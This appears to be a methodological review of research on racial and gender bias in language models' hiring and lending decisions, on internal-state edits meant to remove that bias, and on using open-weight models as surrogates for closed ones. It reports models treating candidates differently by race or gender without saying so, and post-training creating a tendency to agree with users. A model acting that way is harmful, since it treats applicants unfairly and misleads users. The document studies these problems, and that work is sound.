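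The acceptance rates in the paper's appendix allow a rough test of the other explanation, that realistic prompts put more candidates on the borderline. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% in the realistic one. A 2-point gap at 87% is a difference of about 0.18 in log-odds. The same difference at 40% would be a gap of about 4 points, but the observed gap was 11 points, or about 0.46 in log-odds. If the acceptance rates come from the same prompts as the gaps, the borderline effect explains only a small part of the increase, and the realistic details strengthened the preference.

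For the open-weight models, Karvonen and Marks then applied a midpoint edit. They took the race and gender directions from a separate set of synthetic decision scenarios, after dividing each coordinate of the difference by its standard deviation. With $b_d$ as the midpoint for direction $u_d$, the edited state is

$$h' = h - \sum_{d \,\in\, \{\text{race, gender}\}} (h \cdot u_d - b_d)\, u_d$$

They made this change at every token and every layer. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. The change also shrank the gap between candidates linked to historically Black colleges and those linked to mostly White ones. That is evidence that the models used the colleges as a cue to race as well as prestige.

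| Model | MMLU accuracy, before → after | Acceptance rate in the realistic setting, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Correcting bias can't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to it. Closing a 12-point race gap by accepting White candidates at the same rate as Black candidates would raise the average by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap would add another 6. The rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit seems to have made the model more lenient towards everyone, which would matter to an employer even if the groups ended up equal.

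In the study's tests of closed models, the models made biased decisions that their explanations didn't reveal. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either one. Nobody outside the companies could edit the closed models' internal states, so the study can't show whether these models have similar race and gender directions, or whether the same edit would remove their bias. The bias had similar triggers and favoured similar groups in the closed and open-weight models, so a shared cause is plausible but not established.

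### Replications and newer studies

Later work supports the behavioural findings. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications. The direction of bias had reversed between model generations, and only one of the 14 still favoured White names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a preference for women in five models that read Japanese résumés. Fairness instructions didn't remove this preference, but deleting the names nearly did. Deleting names also works on closed models, though the college results show its limits.

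The internal findings have been harder to reproduce. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) studied two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They searched for a part of each model's internal state that, when swapped between two applicants, had the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. In Gemma's university admissions decisions, the best swap matched the effect of swapping the names 85% of the time.

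They then replaced this part of each applicant's state with the average over all applicants. Gemma had admitted 62% of White and 50% of Black applicants, and after the edit it admitted 58% and 63%. The edit slightly reversed the gap, which is good evidence that Gemma had used race. The original bias favoured White applicants, the opposite of what Karvonen and Marks found in larger models.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, examined the internal states of a model whose decisions seemed fair. Gemma-3 12B judged 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications and approved 27.3% of those with White names and 27.1% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one. The two groups' internal states still differed on average, and the difference grew through most of the network. When Tripathy and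 Buckmann added this difference to a middle layer at 40 times its measured size, nearly all of 32 approved applications with White names were denied. The opposite change didn't turn denials for Black names into approvals.

The evidence isn't strong enough to support their conclusion that the model has a hidden bias that tests of its outputs miss. The measured difference was about 1% of the size of the internal state. They multiplied it by about 40, so the push was about 40% of that size, far more than any name produces. The more realistic test, changing the name itself, had almost no effect. Their control used differences between names from the same racial group, which had much less effect. But those differences were also smaller, so the same multiplier gave a weaker push. A random direction of equal length would be a better control.

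In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) reused the hiring task on three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and found no significant gaps in hiring rates between groups. They built an "expertise" direction from statements such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" and their opposites. Adding it raised the hiring rate of Gemma-2 2B from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it cut the rate to 25%. They argue that a person's group changes the model's internal estimate of expertise even when the answers look fair. But in their main test, which used questions about people's jobs, the differences for race and gender weren't significant. The evidence there was stronger for income, which also affected the complexity of the answers.

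### Association tests and what they predict

An older tradition measures bias directly from embeddings, without looking at any decision. The best-known measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It compares how close a word $w$ lies to two lists of words, such as male words $A$ and female words $B$:

$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

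The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. If "engineer" has an average cosine of 0.5 with the male words and 0.3 with the female words, its score is 0.2. If "poet" averages 0.3 with the male words and 0.4 with the female words, its score is −0.1. WEAT adds up the scores for a list of science words, subtracts the total for a list of arts words, and divides the result by the standard deviation.

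In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether the WEAT score predicts harm. They deliberately made embeddings more or less biased and built each version into systems that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of trained models, the WEAT score correlated moderately with the bias of the finished system in a few conditions, but in most the correlation was absent or negative.

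Part of the problem was that the internal measure and the application tests covered different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists drawn from the application tests. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed near zero for hate speech. Conversely, *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation from earlier work vanished when the internal measure came from a different dataset.

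In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) used the same prompts to measure gender bias inside newer models and in the text they produced. They gave Llama 3.1 8B openings such as "My friend is a nurse", projected its internal state onto a gender direction, and counted how often it continued with a woman or a man. The model tended to write about women when the profession leaned female internally. When they removed the direction, the gender difference between professions, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.44 to 0.08. This shows that the internal direction affects the text, at least for this task.

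This result is compatible with the earlier one because the two studies made different comparisons. Bouchouchi and colleagues ranked professions within one model, while Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues asked whether models with higher association scores behave worse. The second question matters to someone choosing between two models, and newer evidence still suggests that a higher score doesn't reliably mean worse behavior. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured how strongly eight models, some of them closed, linked Chilean surnames to social status, using the models' answers rather than their embeddings. Gemini 3.6 Flash linked the two very strongly, yet its decisions about matched applicants barely changed with the surname.

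Across the eight models, association scores and decisions correlated at 0.20, but with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The decisions are more informative, since in five of the models the effect of the surname was statistically limited to less than 0.1 standard deviations. An association score is therefore a reason to test a model's decisions, but it is a poor substitute for that test.

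### Whether post-training removes bias or hides it

Base models often can't do the task, which makes it hard to compare their decisions with those of their post-trained versions. Tripathy and Buckmann found that the base version of Gemma-3 12B approved every mortgage, whatever the credit score. A test of its decisions would show no racial gap simply because it approved everyone. Comparing the two versions' internal states on identical text avoids this problem.

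Several studies suggest that training mostly hides bias. Bouchouchi and colleagues took models that had already had post-training and fine-tuned them on more than 12,000 examples from bias benchmarks. On a scale from −1 (always a man) to 1 (always a woman), Llama's score for "electrician" moved from −0.90 to −0.17. The gender associations inside the model weakened but still ranked the professions in much the same order. The most convincing evidence is that the model's bias didn't fall at all when it wrote bedtime stories. The researchers also brought the stereotypes back by asking for descriptions typical of the 1950s, but this is weaker evidence, because an unbiased model that knows some history would comply too.

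*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) directly compared internal states with answers in models that also take images. Some workers, such as florists and nurses, appeared female in the internal states, but some or most of the models called them male when forced to choose. The base model already had this asymmetry, and post-training amplified it.

Other results show that post-training changes a model's internals. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. In one test, they asked the model whether it agreed that "black" goes with negative words. In the other, they had it match "black" and "white" to words.

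| Test | Unbiased result | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stereotype | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Matches "black" with the negative word | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

In the 8B version, the post-trained model mostly represented "black" and "white" as colours, while the base model gave colour and race about equal weight. When Sun and colleagues inserted the internal states for the racial meaning, stereotyped matches fell from 97% to 71%. They think the safeguards from post-training only work if the model represents the question as being about race.

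Two things weaken the claim that post-training increased racial bias. Both of the base model's results are fairly close to 50%, as they would also be if the model barely followed the instructions. When names replaced the colour words, the post-trained model gave the stereotyped answer only 38.5% of the time, so part of the 91.4% may reflect the associations of black and white as colours. The evidence that post-training changed how the model represents the words is stronger.

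Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) compared the chat version of Llama 2 7B with its base version and an older model, BERT. They found the strongest link between a model's internal associations and its text in the chat version. If post-training only hid bias, that link should be weaker in the chat version than in the base version.

Post-training may even add a bias. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found that, over the stages of post-training, models came to make people in stories female more often than US employment figures would suggest. Words for women outnumbered words for men by only 7.7% in the fine-tuning data, too little to explain the shift. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that base models contained little of the internal directions behind a post-trained model's tendency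 to agree with users. This shows that post-training can create a bias the base model hardly had, although the tendency to agree with users isn't a social bias.

Post-training hides some associations, changes how the model represents others, and probably introduces a few. Claims that post-training "only masks" bias are safest when limited to the attribute and task that the researcher tested.

### How these methods go wrong

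A probe for race may pick up other attributes. Names that suggest race also differ in how common they are and in the social class they suggest, so a "race" direction may partly reflect those differences. Social bias also seems harder to detect with probes than other biases. In *CogBias* (2026), which used two models with about 70 billion parameters, probes for social bias were less accurate than probes for errors of judgement, and the pattern across layers differed between the models. Failing to find an attribute is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders, which break internal states into separate features, and found no feature for race, even though they could flip the model's decisions with a race direction.

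Adding a direction to a model may change its decisions even if the model doesn't normally base them on that direction. Adding Fuentes and Mueller's expertise direction made Llama 3 8B hire more people. But without this edit, the candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted.

**An edit can remove the gap by breaking the model.** When Nguyen and Tan deleted the part of Gemma's internal state that represented race in a hiring task, their bias score fell to a perfect 0 because Gemma rejected everyone. Deleting a random part of the same size had the same effect. Researchers should report acceptance rates, accuracy on an unrelated test and the result of the random control along with the gap. Similarly, on benchmarks with an "unknown" option, an edit that makes the model answer "unknown" more often will improve its score on ambiguous questions without making it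 fairer.

**Reducing one bias can increase another.** *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) found that edits aimed at education reduced gender bias but increased racial bias. Some edits mainly affect the bias they target. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the gender direction from a Mistral model cut the share of gender-related recommendations by about 17 points and barely changed the race-related ones.

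**An edit may work for only one prompt format.** Nguyen and Tan's edit carried over from admissions to hiring. But when they presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list, the edit cut the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. Karvonen and Marks transferred their directions from synthetic scenarios to real résumés more successfully, perhaps because they used larger models and a gentler edit. Test prompts should differ in format from the prompts used to find the direction.

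**Small models may not represent large ones.** Most of these experiments used models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest model Karvonen and Marks tested had 27 billion. Even the direction of the effects varies among models of these sizes. Gemma 2B favoured White applicants where larger models favoured Black ones, and the one-sided steering effect in Gemma-3 12B ran the opposite way in Qwen2.5 14B. Researchers should repeat the edit on the largest open-weight model they can access before making a claim about large models, which may require a shared service such as NDIF.

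## Comparing closed and open-weight models in one study

*Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) compares how well the confidence scores of GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, separate right answers from wrong ones on twelve sets of questions. Stated confidence, the only method that worked for both models, had an average AUROC of 0.65 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for Llama 2. Llama 2's token probabilities averaged 0.74, but because that figure comes from a different method, it does not show that Llama 2's confidence is more useful than GPT-4's.

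### What a raw gap contains

The method is only one of several things that usually differ between a closed and an open-weight model.

| Difference | How it can produce a gap | What the researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring method | One model gets a score from token probabilities, the other from stated confidence | Use one method for both |
| Capability | A more accurate model looks less overconfident | Compare at similar accuracy |
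| Size | Larger models are often less sensitive to wording | Include open-weight models of several sizes, since providers rarely publish theirs |
| Post-training | It changes confidence, refusals and the treatment of groups | Include open-weight models from several developers |
| Surrounding system | A hidden system prompt or filter changes the answers | Send every model the same visible instructions, and limit the claim to the service |
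| The individual model | Any two models differ, even two open-weight ones | Test several models in each group |

Researchers can't remove the surrounding system from the comparison, which is the credit assignment problem that Michaelov and colleagues describe.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change its answers, so a gap between closed and open-weight models reflects which models companies choose to publish and how they built them, rather than an effect of openness. Access does determine which measuring method is used, and the method's contribution to the gap can be measured.

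### Measuring the open-weight models twice

1. **Measure every model with the same output-only method**, such as stated confidence in a second call, on the same questions.
2. **Measure the open-weight models again with fuller access.** Keep the questions the same and, if possible, the answers too, so that only the confidence score changes. If the models reason first, average the answer's probability over several reasoning traces.
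3. **Subtract one result from the other within each open-weight model.** The difference is the method effect for that model.
4. **Compare the closed and open-weight models using step 1 only**, and report the method effects separately.

The calibration errors (ECE) in this table are invented:

| Model | Stated confidence | Token probabilities | Method effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 0.12 | Not available | Unknown |
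| Open-weight model A | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Open-weight model B | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Open-weight model C | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

A study that used the most detailed data available for each model would compare 0.12 with model A's 0.07 and find the closed model worse by 0.05. With stated confidence for both, the closed model is better by 0.03. The raw gap is the sum of the like-for-like gap and the method effect:

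$$(0.12 - 0.07) = (0.12 - 0.15) + (0.15 - 0.07)$$

$$0.05 = -0.03 + 0.08$$

The method effect is larger than the gap it helped to produce, and it reverses the ranking.

Real method effects can be just as large. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) had the open-weight Qwen3 32B judge whether actions proposed by other models, such as software calls, were correct. They measured its confidence in two ways, by asking for a score from 0 to 100 and by reading the log-probability of its yes-or-no verdict. AUROC was higher with the log-probability, by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets but by only 0.02 on the sixth, where the calls lacked a required value. The model was the same, so size and training can't explain the gain. A method effect therefore depends on the questions as well as the model, and a researcher can't reuse an estimate from a published study that used different questions.

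### Why the correction may not transfer

Three open-weight models are too few to correct the closed model's score reliably. The three invented method effects average 0.05, and subtracting that average would put the closed model's token-probability ECE at 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07. But the 95% prediction interval for a fourth model's method effect runs from about −0.10 to 0.20, so the closed model's ECE could be anywhere from 0 to 0.22. Even that range assumes that the closed model resembles the open-weight ones.

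Some older closed models returned log-probabilities, which allows a check on real data. In the results of Tao and colleagues, the method effect on ECE was 0.02 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.08 for Qwen3 32B without reasoning, an average of 0.05. Applying that average to two closed models gives:

| Closed model | Stated confidence | Corrected estimate | Actual token-probability ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
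| Grok 3 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The correction helped somewhat for GPT-4.1 but moved the estimate for Grok 3 in the wrong direction. Post-training is a likely reason, because it moved the two kinds of calibration in opposite directions in the Qwen3 pairs. A model's method effect therefore depends on training that closed providers don't describe.

When a model is trained to predict whether other models' answers are correct, its ranking of answers seems to carry over to new models better than its calibration does. Hayes and colleagues trained such a predictor on answers from seven language models. Its AUROC was 0.86 on new answers from those seven and averaged 0.81 on thirteen models it had never seen. But on four unseen open-weight models, its ECE was 0.26. Adjusting its probabilities using about 100 labelled answers reduced the ECE to between 0.06 and 0.08.

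That repair isn't possible for a closed model's token probabilities, because there are none to adjust. The open-weight results still help work out what a conclusion would require. In the invented example, the closed model would beat model A on token probabilities only if its method effect were above 0.05. Since only one of the three open-weight models exceeds that value, the study should claim an advantage only in stated confidence.

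### Equal samples, equal effort and similar capability

**Equal samples** means the same questions, wordings and number of runs for every model. Researchers often give closed models fewer questions to save money, as in ImplicitBBQ. Smaller samples raise ECE, so this alone can make a closed model look worse calibrated. Researchers should compare models only on the questions that every model received and answered, and report refusals separately.

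**Equal reasoning effort** is harder to arrange, because each provider defines its own effort settings. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026) set both the open-weight Qwen-3.8 27B and the closed GPT-5.6 Sol to "medium". Reporting the setting is good practice, but the two models may still do very different amounts of reasoning. Output tokens per answer, including hidden reasoning, are a better guide, though only a rough one because tokenizers differ. Running each model at two or three settings shows whether the ranking depends on effort. If the closed model's reasoning can't be turned off, the open-weight models should be run with reasoning on too.

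Similar capability matters because most of the measures depend on accuracy. Suppose two models state 92% confidence in every answer, but the closed one is right 90% of the time and the open-weight one 75%. Their ECEs are 0.02 and 0.17, although they express confidence identically. A researcher who reported only the ECEs would credit the closed model with better judgement of its own answers.

One remedy is to sort the questions into bands of difficulty, plot each model's ECE against its accuracy in each band, and compare the models where their accuracies overlap. The bands should be based on other models' results or the dataset's own difficulty ratings. Sorting by the answers under study would put a model's unlucky guesses in the "hard" band and its lucky ones in the "easy" band, which distorts its calibration in both.

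If the accuracies don't overlap, a smaller or older closed model may be a closer match for the open-weight one. The result then applies to that closed model and shouldn't be presented as a finding about the newest one.

### Error bars that respect repeated questions

A study with 500 questions in ten wordings has 5,000 answers per model, but they aren't 5,000 independent pieces of evidence. A model that gets a question right in one wording will usually get it right in the others. If $m$ is the number of answers per question, $N$ the total number of answers and $\rho$ the correlation between answers to the same question, the standard error of the accuracy $p$ is

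$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} \times \sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, the correct standard error is 1.4 percentage points, but ignoring the repetition gives 0.6. Using the smaller figure could make an unremarkable 2-point gap between models look convincing.

ECE and AUROC have no such simple formula, but a bootstrap that resamples whole questions works for any measure:

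1. Draw 500 questions at random from the 500, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every answer to each drawn question, from every model and both measuring methods.
3. Recalculate the gap between the models and the method effects.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Calculating the gap within each resample also accounts for the models having answered the same questions. Separate error bars for each model would usually make the gap look less certain than it is.

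This interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of models. A study of two closed and three open-weight models can measure the gap between those models very precisely and still provide little evidence about closed models in general. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so three Qwen models are weaker evidence about open-weight models than three from different developers.

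### What to report

Along with the run record described earlier, a comparison should give:

- the method behind every figure, and the access it needed
- results from the method that all the models share, before any others
- both measurements for each open-weight model, and the method effect for each rather than only the average
- the number of questions, wordings and runs, and how many replies each model lost to refusals or failed parsing
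- accuracy next to every measure of calibration or sensitivity
- the effort setting and the average number of output tokens per answer
- intervals for the gaps, calculated by resampling questions
- whether each conclusion concerns a model, a service or a group of models

### When an open-weight model can stand in for a closed one

Some questions, such as which internal states affect a decision, need access that no closed model allows. Researchers then often study an open-weight model as a surrogate and assume that the closed model works similarly. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested how far this assumption holds.

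The study used eleven models: four from the Llama family, four from Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The main test was BoolQ, a set of passages with true-or-false questions. For each of 3,270 prompts, the study measured the log-odds of "true" against "false", then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much the log-odds changed. If the log-odds are 3.0 with the full prompt and 0.5 without one sentence, that sentence has an attribution of 2.5, because including it raises the log-odds of "true" by that amount.

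For each pair of models, they calculated the squared correlation ($r^2$) between the two sets of log-odds, and again between the two sets of attributions. A value of 1 means that one model's figures predict the other's perfectly. These are the medians for the 30 pairs of an open-weight model and a model they treated as closed:

| BoolQ prompts | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on attributions |
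|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Correct answer is "true", and both models are right | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Correct answer is "false", and both models are right | 0.15 | 0.49 |

In the top row, models appear to agree on the answer more than on the evidence for it, mostly because true and false statements form two clusters. When two models both give positive log-odds to true statements and negative log-odds to false ones, the correlation is high even if their confidence within each cluster is unrelated. Looking at one answer at a time removes the clusters and most of the difference between the columns. Among questions that both models get right, the order reverses, though selecting only correct answers also narrows the range of log-odds and so lowers the correlation.

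The lower rows matter more for a study of calibration because they show that, when both models give the same correct answer, an open-weight model's confidence only weakly predicts the closed model's confidence.

The figure of 0.40 for attributions is more robust. Repeated runs of the same model agreed so closely that noise alone would not have kept any pair of models below 0.91. The median across all pairs was 0.45, and shuffling the attributions among similar sentences still gave 0.17, so some of the agreement doesn't depend on what the sentences say. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, the median for the same 30 pairs fell to 0.13.

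Three of the six "closed" models were large Llamas, which the team reached through an API because it lacked the hardware to run them. Half of the 30 pairs therefore compare two open-weight models. Leaving out the three pairs in which both models were Llamas barely changes the medians, which become 0.66 and 0.39, but the study doesn't report separate medians for the GPT and Gemini models. It also has no direct evidence about Claude and GPT-5, the closed models that researchers most want to understand, because it had to exclude models that don't return log-probabilities.

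### Similar attention, different effects

Attention weights show how strongly a model draws on each earlier token, and researchers sometimes treat similar attention as a sign that two models work alike. In the five models that Chlenski and colleagues could run themselves, average attention to each sentence agreed closely between models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90. But one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another model's attributions ($r^2$ of 0.002).

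Part of this is unavoidable, because attention weights are never negative, while deleting a sentence can move the answer in either direction. A fairer test ignores direction and measures how well attention predicts the size of the effect. For sentences in the passage, attention explained about 12 to 14% of the variation in effect size, while the distance a deletion moved the surrogate's internal state explained 43%. Measurements inside one model can therefore help predict how another responds, but attention is a poor choice of measurement.

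The study also tested when an explanation from a surrogate is most likely to hold, using Qwen 2.5 14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o. On the one-third of prompts where Qwen's answer depended most on a single sentence in the passage, the two models had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched GPT-4o on 63% of the first group, so word overlap accounts for some of the agreement. Selecting the prompts on which Qwen was most confident didn't help.

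A surrogate is least useful for explaining errors that it doesn't make. When one of the six target models answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, the same sentence was most influential for both models only 40 to 49% of the time, even on the favourable prompts. This is a serious limitation because researchers often want to explain errors.

Prompt sensitivity transferred even less well. Chlenski and colleagues gave all eleven models ten alternative system prompts for 400 questions about whether one text follows from another. The average agreement between models on the resulting log-odds was 0.48, but their agreement on how each new prompt shifted them was only 0.09. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which come from the same developer, agreement was 0.84 on the log-odds and 0.10 on the shifts. A surrogate therefore can't show which of a closed model's answers will change with the prompt. The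 study didn't test whether it could predict the total number of changes.

### Borrowing an open-weight model's confidence

Shrivastava and colleagues used a surrogate for a more modest purpose, which was to predict whether a closed model's answer is right. They took the answer from GPT-4 and the confidence from Llama 2 70B, which answered the same question separately. They also tried mixing the two models' confidence:

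$$c = (1-\alpha)\, c_{\text{GPT-4}} + \alpha\, c_{\text{Llama 2}}$$

| AUROC | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own stated confidence | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2's probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Mixture | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Llama 2's probability alone improved results greatly for GPT-3.5 but hardly at all for GPT-4. The mixture helped GPT-4 more, mainly by breaking ties between answers with the same stated confidence. GPT-4 had stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of its answers, and an $\alpha$ of 0.001, just large enough to order tied answers, gave nearly the full gain.

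Llama 2's probability is for its own answer, which may differ from GPT-4's. If GPT-4 answers B and Llama 2 answers C with 90% probability, the method assigns 90% confidence to B. The method works to the extent that the same questions are hard for both models, so it measures question difficulty rather than anything about GPT-4's answer.

Later tests on harder tasks have been less encouraging. Hayes and colleagues sampled five answers from a small Qwen model and used the agreement among them to predict whether other models' answers were correct. The AUROC was 0.47, no better than chance. Using Qwen as a surrogate may not be the cause, because sampling an open-weight target model directly also gave results near chance on the same kind of hard questions.

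King and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open-weight MiniMax-M3, which used software tools to complete long tasks. They took two scores from an outside judge, Qwen-3.8 27B. One was the average token probability it gave to the agent's final action, and the other was the confidence it stated after reading the record of the whole task. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

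| Benchmark | Surrogate's token probability | Surrogate's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.10 / 0.47 | 0.18 / 0.66 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (office systems) | 0.22 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 0.60 |
| SkillsBench (long, varied tasks) | 0.16 / 0.46 | 0.41 / 0.65 |

Token probabilities look much better calibrated, but on two of the three benchmarks they didn't separate successes from failures. On the software repairs, they stayed close to their average of 0.69, while the agents succeeded 73% of the time. This is the weakness of ECE described earlier, so a study that borrows confidence also has to report AUROC.

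Zhao and colleagues avoid the mismatch between answers by having the surrogate score the action the other model proposed. Over five datasets, the surrogate's verdict had an AUROC only 0.02 higher than the agent's own stated confidence (95% interval 0.002 to 0.043). The advantage was larger where repeated sampling fails. Two closed agents proposed the same action in about 95% of repeated runs, so agreement between runs predicted correctness poorly (0.57 to 0.62), while the best surrogate scores reached 0.72 to 0.77. The paper doesn't name the closed models, so nobody can check the result on the same ones.

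In some settings in the same study, the surrogate gave wrong actions higher probabilities than right ones, because a common default value looked more likely than the unusual value the task required. A researcher who read the probabilities directly, without labelled examples, wouldn't know that the wrong actions were scoring higher.

These methods can help a user decide which answers to check, but none of them measures the closed model's own calibration. A low ECE for the borrowed score describes the surrogate's predictions, and the closed model may still be badly overconfident in its answers.

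### Testing a surrogate before relying on it

Researchers comparing a closed model with an open-weight one should test the specific claim they make. For example, to argue that a closed hiring assistant uses a college's name in the same way as an open-weight model, a researcher should delete or change the college in the applications given to both and compare the decisions. The models could choose the same applicants for different reasons, so agreement on whom to interview isn't enough. This check is especially important for social bias, since even open-weight models differ in which group they favour.

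Without log-probabilities, the comparison has to use how often each answer appears over repeated runs. The BoolQ prompts had about eight deletable parts each. Testing 200 such prompts with 20 runs per version would take about 38,000 calls, or roughly $380 at Claude Opus 5.5's price with 500 output tokens per call. As with control prompts, the set should include many prompts on which the closed model gives different answers across runs.

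Sampling noise will also make the surrogate look worse than it is. Chlenski and colleagues give a limit for this. If $\rho_S$ is the correlation between two repeated measurements of the surrogate and $\rho_T$ the same for the closed model, then

$$r^2 \leq \rho_S\, \rho_T$$

An open-weight model run locally can have a $\rho_S$ of 1. If two sets of 20 runs on the closed model correlate at only 0.5, no surrogate could score above 0.5, and an observed score of 0.3 would be 60% of the maximum.

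The result also holds for only a limited time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave identical log-probabilities in five repeated runs, but its attributions correlated at only 0.93 with those from two months earlier, because the service had changed in between. A researcher should run the surrogate test in the same weeks as the main study, and repeat it if the control prompts show a change.
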